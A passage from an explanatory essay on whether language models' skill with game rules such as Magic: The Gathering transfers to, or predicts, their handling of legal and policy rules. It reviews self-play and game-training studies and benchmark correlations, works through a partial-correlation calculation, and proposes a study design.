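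Skill carried over only partly even between games. Before training, the small model Qwen2.5-7B won 9% of its games of DouDizhu, a popular Chinese card game. After training only on GuanDan, which has similar rules, it won 29%. After training only on mahjong, it won 2%. Training helped little in the other direction, as a version trained on DouDizhu still won only 1% of its rounds of GuanDan. Wang and colleagues conclude that models transfer more knowledge between games with similar rules, which makes transfer from a game like Magic to tax law seem less likely.

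*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite effect on general abilities. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, played against itself and wrote out its reasoning before each move. After it had trained only on Kuhn poker, a version of poker with a three-card deck, its average score on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge rose from 34.0 to 43.4. Training on three games raised it to 44.5.

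Some of these gains may come from learning to give a usable answer rather than from poker, since Qwen3-4B-Base had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had been, gained only 2 points. When Liu and colleagues trained the Qwen model to imitate 25,000 expert games instead of using self-play, its average still rose, to 39.7. The kind and amount of training seem to matter more than whether it involves a game. *Stratagem* (2026) warns that self-play can teach tricks such as "King beats Queen" that are useless elsewhere, and reports better transfer to mathematics and programming when the training favours more general reasoning.

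These experiments didn't test laws or policies. They also address a slightly different question from the fifth premise, because a Magic score could predict how well a model follows a policy even if practising Magic didn't make the model any better at following it.

### The missing correlation

No published study seems to correlate models' scores on game rules with their scores on legal, tax or policy tasks. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) comes fairly close by comparing results on six video games with results on other benchmarks. It finds, for example, that scores on Sokoban and Tetris are most closely related to scores in mathematics and programming. But these games test planning and perception more than reading rules, and the comparison doesn't include law.

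Researchers could calculate a rough figure from CL-bench, which tests the same ten models on new games and on regulations. The game tasks would be easy to separate from the regulation tasks because the tasks carry labels such as "Game Mechanics", according to EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks. One task is about the board game *Twisted Cryptids*, and its checklist requires the answer to state that each player has nine sighting cards.

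Even a high correlation might mean very little, because strong models tend to do well on everything. CL-bench groups games, regulations, mathematics and programming languages into one category, rule system application. In the published averages, models' scores in this category have a correlation of about 0.86 with their scores on carrying out procedures, and about 0.88 with their scores on a rather different skill, finding patterns in data and working with simulations. Ten models are too few for that difference to mean anything, but there is no sign that the scores measure anything specific to rules.

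Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, finds the same problem in a large collection of benchmark results. Standard statistical methods for finding the abilities behind the scores produced one dominant factor, which appeared mainly to reflect the size of the model. A study of Magic would need to remove that influence. One way is a partial correlation, which measures how closely two scores are related among models of equal general ability. If M is the Magic score, P the policy score and G a measure of general ability, it is

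(r_MP − r_MG × r_PG) / √((1 − r_MG²)(1 − r_PG²))

where r_MP is the ordinary correlation between M and P, and so on. Suppose Magic and policy scores have a correlation of 0.80, and each has a correlation of 0.85 with general ability. The partial correlation is only 0.28. If the first figure were 0.90 instead, it would be 0.64, and the Magic test would be adding something useful.

The study could work like this:

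1. Choose at least 40 models of different sizes from many developers. Several versions of one model count for less, because they share most of their training.
2. Give them Magic questions with the rules supplied, using new cards and altered rules so that memory helps less.
3. Give them legal and policy questions, also with the rules supplied. *DeonticBench* (2026) has 6,232 such tasks and includes all the necessary statutes and facts. The corrected tax problems from RuleArena would be a useful addition.
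4. Repeat some questions of each kind with a person arguing for the wrong answer, to compare adherence as well as comprehension.
5. Measure general ability separately, with tests that don't involve supplied rules.
6. Predict each model's policy score from general ability alone, then from general ability and Magic together, leaving that model out when fitting the formula. If the Magic score doesn't make the predictions more accurate, the rulebook has added nothing.

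Forty models may still be too few to distinguish a modest relationship from none. A partial correlation of 0.28 would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.04 to 0.55, which includes zero. For a partial correlation of 0.64, the interval would be roughly 0.41 to 0.80, which is clearly above zero.

The models should also access both sets of rules in the same way. If they could search the statutes but had to read the Comprehensive Rules in one piece, the comparison would partly measure how well they search.

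### Games as a lower bound

The best case for using games in the meantime is that they rule out most other explanations for failure. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows* describes how researchers found blind spots in heavily trained game-playing programs by using Nim, a simple matchstick game in which the correct move is known for every position. A good Magic question similarly has explicit rules, complete facts and one answer. If a model can't combine rules 305.7 and 613.8 with the text it is given, it will probably also struggle with a benefits code whose provisions interact in the same way and whose terms are vaguer. On this view, a model's error rate in Magic is a lower bound on its error rate elsewhere.

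This is persuasive for rules that interact as Magic's do, but it isn't a strict bound.

 

Common sense is a good guide to many policies, but it doesn't help with Magic's layer rules. For example, the models that Sadhu and colleagues tested judged compliance cases nearly as well without the rule as with it. A model could therefore do badly at Magic and still handle an ordinary refund policy well.

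A high score is harder to interpret than a low one. Magic's designers decide what exists in the game and what every word means, so a model can master it without having to judge what counts as a vehicle or what a rule is for. The Call of Cthulhu results show that a model can do very well on plainly worded cases but give way when someone argues. If Magic scores became important to developers, they could train their models on thousands of questions from a rules engine. The scores would rise, but the GuanDan and DouDizhu results suggest that much of the improvement might not carry over to other rules.

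An employer choosing between two models would probably learn more from fifty questions about its own policies, including some in which a customer argues back. Magic questions would be most useful before that, as an easy way to rule out models that can't combine several explicit rules.
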